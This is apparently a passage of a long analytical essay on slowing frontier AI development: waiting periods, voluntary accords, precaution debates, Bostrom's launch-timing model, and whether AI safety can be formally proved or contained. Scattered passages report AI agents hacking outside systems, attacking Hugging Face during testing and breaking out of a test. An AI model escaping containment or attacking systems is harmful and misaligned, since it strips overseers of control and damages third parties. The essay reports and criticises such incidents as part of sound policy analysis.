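In his November essay he proposed legislation that would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would also examine the model, and a government could block its training or release if it posed an unacceptable risk. He also suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones.

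Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related safety work. Anthropic will experiment with a shorter waiting period of 14 days, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

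The delay is a rare case of a company holding back before pretraining, but it is a much weaker precaution than waiting until control is shown. Anthropic decides for itself what counts as enough progress, and nobody else can make it wait longer.

The US government has so far left such decisions to the companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the accord covers frontier models and not only superintelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

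1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of independent board members who receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

These checks could make it harder for a company to ignore its own staff. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, and none of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the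 companies' "self-policing", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

### How much time a delay buys

Critics who want a longer halt think Amodei badly underestimates the time needed. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives the response of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group supports mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, but it doubts that anyone will know with high confidence how to align a superintelligence within a year or two. It thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together.

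The group would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. If China's leaders were determined to race regardless, the group would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing the race.

The group also used a computer model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Amodei's measures. It estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it thought this figure slightly too low. The effect is presumably so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Waiting periods are more effective because they keep the newest model from speeding up research on the next one.

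| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges, and they assume that companies follow the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

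The estimates measure only how much later dangerous AI arrives, not how much safer it might be. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of work by an extra hundred people could help with both even if dangerous AI arrived hardly any later. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) similarly argued that moving researchers to safety work was a sacrifice in itself. Nobody has yet published a measure of what that work has achieved.

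Amodei thinks an extra year or two would make a large difference, but he also says US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right about both, American companies cannot gain the time he wants just by giving up their lead. China would also have to slow down, either under an agreement or because it could not get enough advanced chips. Amodei supports both talks with China and controls on chip exports, so he disagrees with the AI Futures Project partly about the order of steps. The group would pause first and then negotiate, while he would keep building, more slowly, during the talks.

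The deeper disagreement is about how hard the problem is. Amodei writes that "with the right choices" people can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that careful work solves most of the problems with today's systems, but does not expect it to be enough for superintelligence.

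### The climber and the chalk

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) question whether safety work that falls short of complete success helps at all. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Anyone who cares about her should refuse, because the chalk will not prevent the fall but will let her climb high enough to die from it instead of breaking a few bones.

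They apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures put off the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not add the safety measures. The argument is presented as a puzzle, and readers who find the conclusion absurd are asked to say which premise is false.

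The first premise looks like the weakest, since safety measures might prevent failure altogether. But relaxing it may not help much. Suppose a system would fail early and kill 10,000 people without safeguards, but with them would either never fail or fail later and kill a billion. The safeguards would reduce expected deaths only if they had a better than 99.999% chance of preventing the later failure. If that failure would kill only 20,000, any chance above 50% would be enough. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument depends heavily on how fast the possible damage grows.

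The philosophers doubt that safety can become so reliable, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and machines, and preventing all harm takes precision that causing harm does not. Using AI to strengthen the safeguards would not remove this doubt, because the same power could do damage, and even a brief lapse could be disastrous once the systems are strong enough.

Supporters of developing the two together can reply that people learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. This answer is inadequate because the numbers above count only the first failure. If developers carry on after an early disaster, they may reach the later one anyway, in which case leaving out the safeguards will have added deaths without preventing any. An early failure helps overall only if it makes people stop or become much more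 careful. After the Hugging Face attack, companies paused some training for weeks and then went on. But the attack killed nobody, and Cappelen and colleagues are considering failures that kill at least 10,000 people, which might change behaviour far more.

Their third premise describes a real danger for companies like Anthropic. If careful work makes AI seem safe, it can attract money and speed up development of more dangerous systems. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which a successful and responsible company pushes its rivals to adopt better practices. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and being ahead also accelerates the field.

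The philosophers list a ban on some kinds of AI research among the policies that might follow, and they do not conclude that people should build AI recklessly. This is because the argument against chalk applies only while the climber keeps going up, and chalk does no harm to a climber who will come down when her grip starts to fail. For an AI company, coming down would mean pausing when its safeguards are not good enough. Four of the leading companies had weakened or dropped their promise to do so by June 2026.

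## The case against waiting for proof

Many opponents of waiting argue that people learn what is dangerous about a technology mainly by using it, so a ban on using it until they understand the danger would keep them from gaining that understanding. They can hold this view without believing that AI is safe. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the same argument about nuclear power and industrial chemicals long before there were campaigns against superintelligence, and his version is still the strongest general one.

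### Wildavsky on trial without error

In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) stood by his recent argument that trying to remove all risk makes people less safe. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had overheated and released radioactive gas that March, which seemed to count against him. People normally learn by trial and error, he wrote, but opponents of nuclear power wanted no trials without a guarantee against error. Nobody can give that guarantee for anything new, so requiring it would stop every new activity. He thought the steam engine would never have met this requirement. Proving that no harm will occur is also very expensive, because researchers can always imagine another danger to rule out, and it leaves a society less to spend on coping with the danger that actually arrives.

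Wildavsky called prevention "anticipation" and the ability to recover "resilience". In his book *Searching for Safety* (1988), he developed the contrast into a general theory of how societies become safer. He argued that trials reveal faults, people correct them, and the wealth and skill they gain help them with dangers nobody foresaw. The essay *Carrying the Fire* retells his example of two earthquakes. The 1971 earthquake in Los Angeles killed few people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua, Nicaragua, killed thousands the next year. Wildavsky attributed the difference to wealth, though California's building rules, a form of anticipation, presumably helped too.

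Wildavsky did not reject anticipation altogether. According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of his book *Searching for Safety*, he preferred it where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. With a new technology, they can often do neither. Short agreed that long-term safety requires some early risks, but thought Wildavsky gave trial and error too much credit. Scientists find many hazards through deliberate study and monitoring, and some of that work might not have happened if governments had not acted in advance. The people an error harms may also have had no say in the trial. Katzman (1988), in another review, agreed with most of the book but noted that richer is not always safer, since people in Utah lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada.

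People can learn from an error only if they survive it and can still respond. Wildavsky recognised this and wanted people to sample the unknown "in small doses". He favoured a variety of energy sources so that no single failure would be disastrous, and he would have limited nuclear power if it had looked likely to dominate the industry. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) considered a situation in which the slightest error could spread and cause catastrophe, and wrote that people would then need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover".

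So far, people have survived AI's errors and learned from them, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face. That might not be possible with human-level AI. After an ordinary accident at a reactor or chemical plant, people can still shut the plant, treat the injured and change the design. If they lose control of an AI system, they lose the ability to stop and correct it, which they would need to recover. Errors might also happen on a large scale, because a company can run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same flaw. Short stresses that backups work only if they do not fail together.

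Supporters of waiting can therefore claim Wildavsky's own exception. He could answer that opponents of almost any technology can describe an irreversible disaster, so they could stop everything if a description were enough. Only evidence about AI itself can show whether the exception applies. A society can also combine both approaches by strengthening its defences against AI accidents while forbidding the most dangerous step. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, found risk analysis and resilience about equally suitable for such threats, because people usually know enough about a threat to use either.

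### Risks on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises a more basic objection in *The Paralyzing Principle* (*Regulation*, 2002). He argues that a strict demand for safety contradicts itself. He is criticizing the strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires evidence of safety before anyone takes a risk. He thinks no reasonable person could oppose the weak versions.

Refusing to act can also create risks. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people. The strong principle, if applied consistently, would rule out both building the reactor and not building it. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they focus on one danger and overlook others. They also tend to fear losing what they have more than they regret missing a benefit they never had.

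If pausing AI development delayed a cure for cancer, people who might have lived would die, so a strict believer in precaution could approve neither the development nor the pause. But this objection only defeats precaution as a universal rule. Supporters of waiting can still compare the two risks and argue that losing control of superintelligence would be far worse than getting its benefits late.

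Sunstein himself gives them some support in *Laws of Fear* (2005), where he defends a narrower rule for catastrophes. When people cannot say how likely a possible catastrophe is, they should compare the worst outcome of each option and lean towards the option whose worst outcome is least bad, while considering what they would lose by choosing it. The rule depends on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risks, whose odds people can calculate, and uncertainties, whose odds they cannot. Losing control of AI looks like an uncertainty, since there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate the odds.

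Under this rule, the choice depends on the worst outcome of waiting. If that is a few decades without new medicines, the rule clearly favors waiting, because the worst outcome of building is that everyone dies. But opponents of waiting can imagine catastrophes that it might allow or cause, such as an engineered pandemic that advanced AI would have stopped, or a worldwide dictatorship that grows out of enforcing the ban. The rule then gives no clear answer. People still have to judge which of these disasters are plausible, which requires at least a rough idea of how likely each one is.

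### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI calls for an exceptional rule at all. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI is important but will change the world through the same slow steps as electricity and the internet. Developers have to turn a model into useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories.

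Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think most of the risk from AI arises after a model is built, as people put it to use. A persuasive email, for example, is harmless or fraudulent depending on who sends it and why, which the model that wrote it often cannot tell. Email filters and bank checks can therefore do more against fraud than limits on the model. Because adoption is gradual, people also have time to notice problems and fix them. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan summarized the policy as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion", where diffusion means the spread of AI through the economy.

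A companion piece from September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, revised the presentation of the argument more than the argument itself. It says that many of AI's effects are unforeseeable, so institutions must adapt quickly instead of trusting prediction or trying to prevent all harm. It also says the earlier work should have made clearer that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as for catastrophes. A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, defends resilience against a writer who accepts that AI's economic effects look normal so far but thinks its unexpected new abilities justify restrictions on what companies can release. The essay also discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. That reluctance is a problem for opponents of a ban, because people cannot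 rely on defences that governments have not funded.

The events of 2026 suggest that the central premise is only partly right. Slow adoption protects people from harms that need wide use, but it does little about a model that is dangerous while only its developer is using it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so the harm came before any customer had adopted the system. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research as soon as it works. Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to slow this down.

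Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the attack was a laboratory accident with ordinary remedies, such as better sandboxes, and that the victim survived it. They may also be right about the wider economy. The Substack writer oliviahelens disagrees with them overall in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, but thinks they are "probably closer to right than wrong" to doubt that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But those who want to wait worry mainly about superintelligence, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider incoherent as usually described. If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about that, evidence from shops and offices will not reveal the mistake in time.

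### Bostrom's risky operation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book persuaded many people to worry about superintelligence, nevertheless argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a long wait could lead to more deaths than it prevents. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He compares building one to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and who may reasonably wait for a better surgeon but not indefinitely.

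His model counts only people alive today. It assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise that average to about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone at once. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would give people more years on average if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance of failure. That holds for any *x* below about 97%.

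The more useful version lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. Each year of work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, but some people die of other causes in the meantime. For the largest expected number of years of life, people should launch when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one, and *r* measures the speed of safety progress. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Then *m*₀ is 1/40, *m*₁ is 1/1,400 and *r* is about 0.105, so the threshold is 18.6%. The risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far. At that point another year of research would spare about 2% of people from dying in a failed launch, but about 2% would die of other causes when a successful launch could have saved them.

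Bostrom's formulas give these results for several choices:

| Choice | Chance that the launch kills everyone | Average years of life left |
|---|---|---|
| Never launch | None | 40 |
| Launch now | 50% | 700 |
| Launch after 9.4 years | 19% | 910 |
| Launch after 20 years | 6% | 813 |

Even on these assumptions, waiting 20 years would be better for people than launching at once. The calculation is a much stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a long pause. But launching on the best date in the table would still carry almost a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, a risk few supporters of waiting would accept.

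The best time to launch also depends on numbers that nobody knows. If safety work removed only 1% of the risk each year, then at a starting risk of 50% it would be best to launch immediately, because waiting would achieve so little. If people also valued each future year 3% less than the one before, it would be best to wait 29 years. If they thought life after the launch would be twice as good, it would again be best to launch immediately. Bostrom says such changes do not overturn his basic result, which is fair when safety progress is fast but not when it is this slow.

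Two of Bostrom's assumptions make waiting look especially harmful. The first is a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which means that about 21% of people die during the 9.4-year wait. At the real rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 580 million people would die, or roughly 7% of the world's population. The difference matters because the formula depends on the death rate around the time of launch. With a rate of 1%, which allows for today's population growing older, the best wait is about 17 years. The second assumption is an enormous gain in lifespan. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the best wait would be about 20 years, even with a death rate of 2.5%.

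Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing medicine developed without superintelligence could justify waiting much longer, perhaps 50 years. Suleyman hopes to get great medical benefits from specialised systems, and if he succeeded, waiting for superintelligence would do less harm. But Bostrom doubts that weaker AI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials before they reach most people.

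### A pause at the last moment

In a more detailed version of the model, Bostrom divides the time before launch into two periods, before and after the system is built. He expects a burst of safety progress at the start of the second period, because researchers can then study the real system and use its abilities in their work. He therefore favors building the system quickly and pausing before launch, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the system is five years away and the risk starts at 50%. Safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until the system exists, then 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year. Under these assumptions, the best pause lasts 1.3 years.

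Bostrom chose those rates of progress as illustrations and did not measure them. For the model, he also assumed that the system cannot cause a catastrophe until people launch it. Yudkowsky and others who fear losing control think a superintelligence could be dangerous as soon as it exists, even while researchers are still studying it. OpenAI's agents, which were far weaker, broke out during a test. If a system can escape before its launch, the months that Bostrom counts as the most productive could also be among the most dangerous.

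Bostrom adds that a badly run pause could do harm. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later pause that they needed. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI made a dangerous leap when it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent. These are reasons to time and design a pause carefully, and he stresses that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

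Readers have objected to the ethics as well as the numbers. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he reaches 65. On the paper's LessWrong page, one commenter pointed out that a patient agrees to an operation, but a planner would make this choice for everyone. Bostrom replied that people can work out what a choice would mean for them without settling who should make it. He added that he does not endorse counting only existing people, though their interests may be part of a fuller moral view. Another commenter said that earlier generations, reasoning the same way, would have gambled humanity's survival on a tiny chance of living forever. In the exchange that followed,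 Bostrom said that voters and governments usually give little weight to people not yet conceived, and that philosophers often work out what follows from a position for its own sake.

### When future generations count

Counting people who are not yet born changes the answer a great deal. If people die of old age during a pause, humanity still continues, but extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on this view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. He left future generations out of the 2026 paper.

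A small change to his model shows the size of the effect. If only humanity's survival matters, the main risk of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, destroys humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI still starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after about 38 years, when the risk from AI has fallen just below 1%. When only the interests of existing people counted, the best time was after 9.4 years, at a risk of nearly 19%.

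In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept larger risks. The people who decide when to launch AGI might therefore choose an earlier date than future generations would want, even if everyone agreed about the danger.

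Neither calculation supports waiting for proof. In both, the risk keeps falling without reaching zero, and eventually another year of waiting does more harm than it prevents. But both assume that safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and nobody knows how to measure that rate.

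## Whether safety can be proved mathematically in advance

A mathematical proof of safety would rule out a stated kind of failure altogether, so nobody would need to measure how fast the risk from AI is falling. Yampolskiy wants such a proof for superintelligence but doubts that anyone can supply one, partly because of theorems about what computers cannot decide. Those theorems are correct, but they rule out much less than people often suppose.

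### A program that does harm only if another one stops

The halting problem is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve this problem for every program and input. If a perfect predictor existed, somebody could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of the result, looping forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if the prediction is "runs forever". The prediction would be wrong either way, so a perfect predictor cannot exist.

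Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, turned it into an argument about AI:

1. Suppose a checker could take any program and input and always report correctly whether running them would harm people.
2. Take any program, T, with any input. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation from the outside world and then, once T has stopped, does something harmful.
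3. If T stops, the new program does harm. If T runs forever, the new program never reaches the harmful step.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops.
5. This would work for every T, so the checker would solve the halting problem. No such checker can exist.

For example, T might check each even number above 2 in turn and stop if it found one that is not the sum of two primes. To judge the new program, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that there is no such number.

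Henry Gordon Rice had proved a more general result, now called Rice's theorem, in 1953. It concerns a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. "Never gives instructions for making a weapon" is such a property, once someone has defined it precisely. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text, such as its length, which can be found by counting the lines. The proof uses the same construction, with some other behaviour in place of the harmful act.

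### Proving one program safe

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle, because it could run any program. But their theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, and people can still prove properties of a particular program.

An example used by Alfonseca and colleagues now supports this point. A "busy beaver" is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before stopping. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, mathematicians believed that about 40 programs with five internal states ran forever but could not prove it. In 2024 an online group of volunteers settled every five-state case with a proof checked by computer.

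A checker can also avoid Rice's theorem by sometimes giving no verdict. It could approve only programs that come with a valid proof of safety and reject the rest. People who want to wait for proof are asking for such a rule, since they want to stop any developer who lacks a proof. Rice's theorem is therefore no objection to their demand, though it means the rule would reject some safe systems.

Engineers have already proved important software correct. The kernel of an operating system is the core that keeps programs from interfering with one another. In 2009 a team in Australia finished a proof that the code of one kernel, seL4, does what its formal specification says, whatever the programs running on it do. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof has about 200,000 lines and took some 20 person-years. The team had designed the kernel to be small and easy to reason about, so they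 did not have to solve the halting problem.

The proof assumed, among other things, that the processor worked as its manual described. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two ways of reading protected data by exploiting shortcuts inside common processors. A proof that relies on this assumption cannot rule out such attacks.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that such methods work for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that a superintelligence could not be restricted in this way and still help with epidemics or climate change, because its input would be the state of the whole world. It is reasonable to worry that a proof would be hard to find for such a system, but Rice's theorem does not establish that it would be.

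*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) uses the work of Turing and Gödel to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. Even so, people may be able to prove some facts about its behavior. The author of a chess program usually cannot predict its next move, but can prove that the move will be legal.

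The physicist Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, questions whether Rice's theorem applies to containment. The theorem covers only inputs and outputs, and containment may also depend on what happens in between. Two machines could give the same harmless answers, even if one of them first wrote a secret in its memory, where somebody might read it, and then erased it. Fox concludes that nobody has yet shown whether an algorithm could decide containment, though he expects that none can. Alfonseca and colleagues' proof still applies to the simpler question of whether a machine's outputs do harm.

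### Systems that always stop

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI so that the halting problem never arises. Designers would start with components they had proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. They would also ensure that the system always stops within a fixed number of steps, for instance by adding a counter that shuts it down.

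If a system always stops, a second program, the judge, can check each output before anyone receives it and replace a bad one with a harmless default. Designers could prove before training that every output released will pass the judge, because this depends on how the parts fit together and not on what the model learns. But the outputs will be safe only if the judge correctly identifies harmful ones, and Melo and colleagues admit that defining the judge is the main difficulty. A judge that checks an agent's actions one at a time may also miss a harmful plan spread over many steps.

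They also acknowledge that stopping does not make a machine safe, since it can still do harm before it stops.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that a finite system can still be too large to check. Chess, for example, has about 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for any computer to check. Melo and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that even one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, and suggest limiting systems to around 2^80 states, which is still about a trillion trillion.

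Gumbau Mezquita also cites a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every safety requirement, whether all possible finite machines would meet it. A developer with one machine and one requirement does not need such an algorithm. The theorem would matter more for a system that could turn itself into any other system.

### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's main new result concerns systems that rewrite themselves. In the proof, self-modification is a rule that turns each program into its successor. If the rule depends on what a program does and not on how it is written, then whether the program's safety status stays the same after the change is also a property of its behaviour. Rice's theorem therefore applies again under further mild conditions, chiefly that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. No algorithm can then decide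 for every program whether the next change will alter its safety status.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if people know a system is safe today, no algorithm can tell them whether it will stay safe. If so, only a system that has stopped changing could have a lasting safety certificate. But the conclusion does not follow for every rule the theorem covers. In the paper's example, a "safe" program is one that answers every input, and the change leaves it able to answer at most one. Anyone who knows that such a program is safe now therefore knows that its successor will not be. The theorem still holds here, but only because no algorithm can tell which programs are safe to begin with.

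The conclusion is correct for some other rules. Suppose the new version of a system will do harm if a calculation in the old version would ever finish. People could then know the old version was safe but have no general way to predict whether the new one would be.

Developers could also let the system make only a small set of changes to itself that they had proved harmless, in which case Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the theorem may not apply. They could stop the system after each change and check it again, or accept a guarantee that is less than certain. Each option reduces capability, takes more time or gives less confidence. Gumbau Mezquita considers a system with such limits no longer fully general. By that standard people are not fully general either, since nobody can rewrite their own brain at will. A human-level AI could do most of the work people do without being free to rewrite itself.

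### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network has no learned weights before pretraining, so developers cannot yet prove how the model will behave unless its design guarantees that behavior for any weights. They can still prove properties of the training software or of a filter around the finished model.

Proof is difficult even after training. Melo and colleagues point out that a simple network with an input of *L* bits has 2^*L* possible inputs, so in principle somebody could test them all. But a 28-by-28-pixel black-and-white image has 784 bits, so there are about 10²³⁶ possible images, too many to test. Verification tools therefore check whole groups of inputs at once. In many networks, the inputs fall into regions within which the output follows a linear formula, so a tool can check a region without testing every point in it.

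In 2017 a team at Stanford University published Reluplex, a tool of this kind, and tested it on experimental networks for preventing collisions between drones. Each network had about 300 artificial neurons and took in a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. The team proved, for example, that a network would advise a sharp right turn whenever another aircraft was close and approaching from the left. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which in practice means that the time needed can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

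Later tools have proved properties of image-recognition networks with millions of weights, but these properties are usually narrow. One example is that no slight change in the brightness of one photograph will change how the network labels it. Such a result applies only to pictures very close to that photograph.

Frontier models are far larger, and their safety requirements are also harder to state mathematically. An engineer can describe "close and approaching from the left" with a few inequalities, but nobody has a comparable formula for "does not help people make weapons", because the inputs are ordinary language and the harm depends on what the reader does next.

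### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and co-authors including Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark set out a research programme called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what people are unsure about. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

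A simple example is a greenhouse controller that reads the temperature once a minute and turns the heater off at 28°C. It is much harder to prove the safety of a machine that makes DNA to order, one of the applications that Dalrymple and his co-authors discuss.

| Part | Greenhouse heater | DNA machine |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The heater warms the air by at most 1°C a minute, and the air never warms when it is off | How any DNA sequence could affect people |
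| Safety specification | The air, which starts below 28°C, never goes above 30°C | The risk of harmful use stays below a set limit |
| What the verifier must prove | The air stays below 29°C | Each sequence the machine makes is within the limit |

The greenhouse proof is short. If the last reading was just under 28°C, the air can gain at most one degree before the next reading, when the controller turns the heater off. But on a hot day the sun could push the temperature to 35°C. The error would be in the world model, which left out the sun, and not in the proof.

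Critics of the programme think the same problem would defeat it in any application that matters. Andrew Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to look for design errors in the computer system that helped it land, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely or that a faulty transistor would not ruin the mission. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

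He argues that, for the DNA machine, the world model would have to predict what a new virus would do inside a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, an impressive achievement at the time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a good enough simulation would need detailed measurements of a real body as its starting point. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 million gigabytes. People would also have to show that the machine in the laboratory matched the one in the proof, with no defects or secret changes.

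Dickson is most convincing about guarantees that no harm at all will occur. But a safety rule does not always need an exact prediction. Engineers can use cautious limits on a bridge's load and the strength of its steel instead of simulating every atom. A DNA machine could make only sequences that biologists already understand well. It would reject many harmless orders, and its safety would still depend on what biologists knew, but it would not require simulating a body.

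Steve Omohundro, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, similarly replies that the halting problem is irrelevant because engineers would design systems to be verifiable. Engineering already has tested models of materials, fluids and circuits, and researchers are translating some of this knowledge into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

When commenters pressed him, Omohundro described a narrower aim of protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. He wanted proofs that software has no security holes, that chips do not leak secret keys, and that hardware limits how much computing power an AI system can use. He did not claim that anyone could prove a brain-like network will always act safely. One commenter objected that a hostile AI system could build its own equipment somewhere that nobody had secured. Omohundro agreed that hidden systems could be a huge problem, and said the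 period before everyone adopted proven infrastructure would be the most dangerous.

Another commenter pointed out that it is much easier to prove that a program does its own job than that it will never damage something else. A series of ordinary requests might set off an unknown bug in a stranger's server. To rule that out, the world model would need to include that server and its bug. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did this kind of damage, since its computers were not part of the system under test.

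### Letting AI write the proofs

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark (2025) proposed using powerful neural networks to discover useful methods and write them out as ordinary software, together with proofs that the software meets its specification. People would then run the software instead of the network, which avoids having to prove things about the network itself. He calls this "vericoding".

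The approach depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Tegmark says a proof checker needs only about 300 lines of Python code, so people could trust the checker even if they could not follow the proof. Proof checking also answers part of an argument in Gumbau Mezquita's paper, that any supervisor able to judge a general AI system would itself be a general AI system in need of a supervisor. A small, fixed checker can judge the work of a much more capable system if that system has to supply the proof. However, as Gumbau Mezquita notes, the system cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long or too hard to find.

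Tegmark's figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding*, in which Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked existing language models to write a program and a proof for each.

| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus/Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Each language was tested on a different set of problems, so the figures do not show that one language is three times as easy as another. On the simpler task of proving that existing Dafny code was correct, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. These results date from 2025, and models have since become much better at writing proofs.

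However, a high success rate can be misleading. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs using another team's method. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on one standard set of coding tasks. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a proof tied to a separate specification, and about 95% contained no general statement of what the result should be. For those programs, the verifier showed little more than that the code was well formed and would finish.

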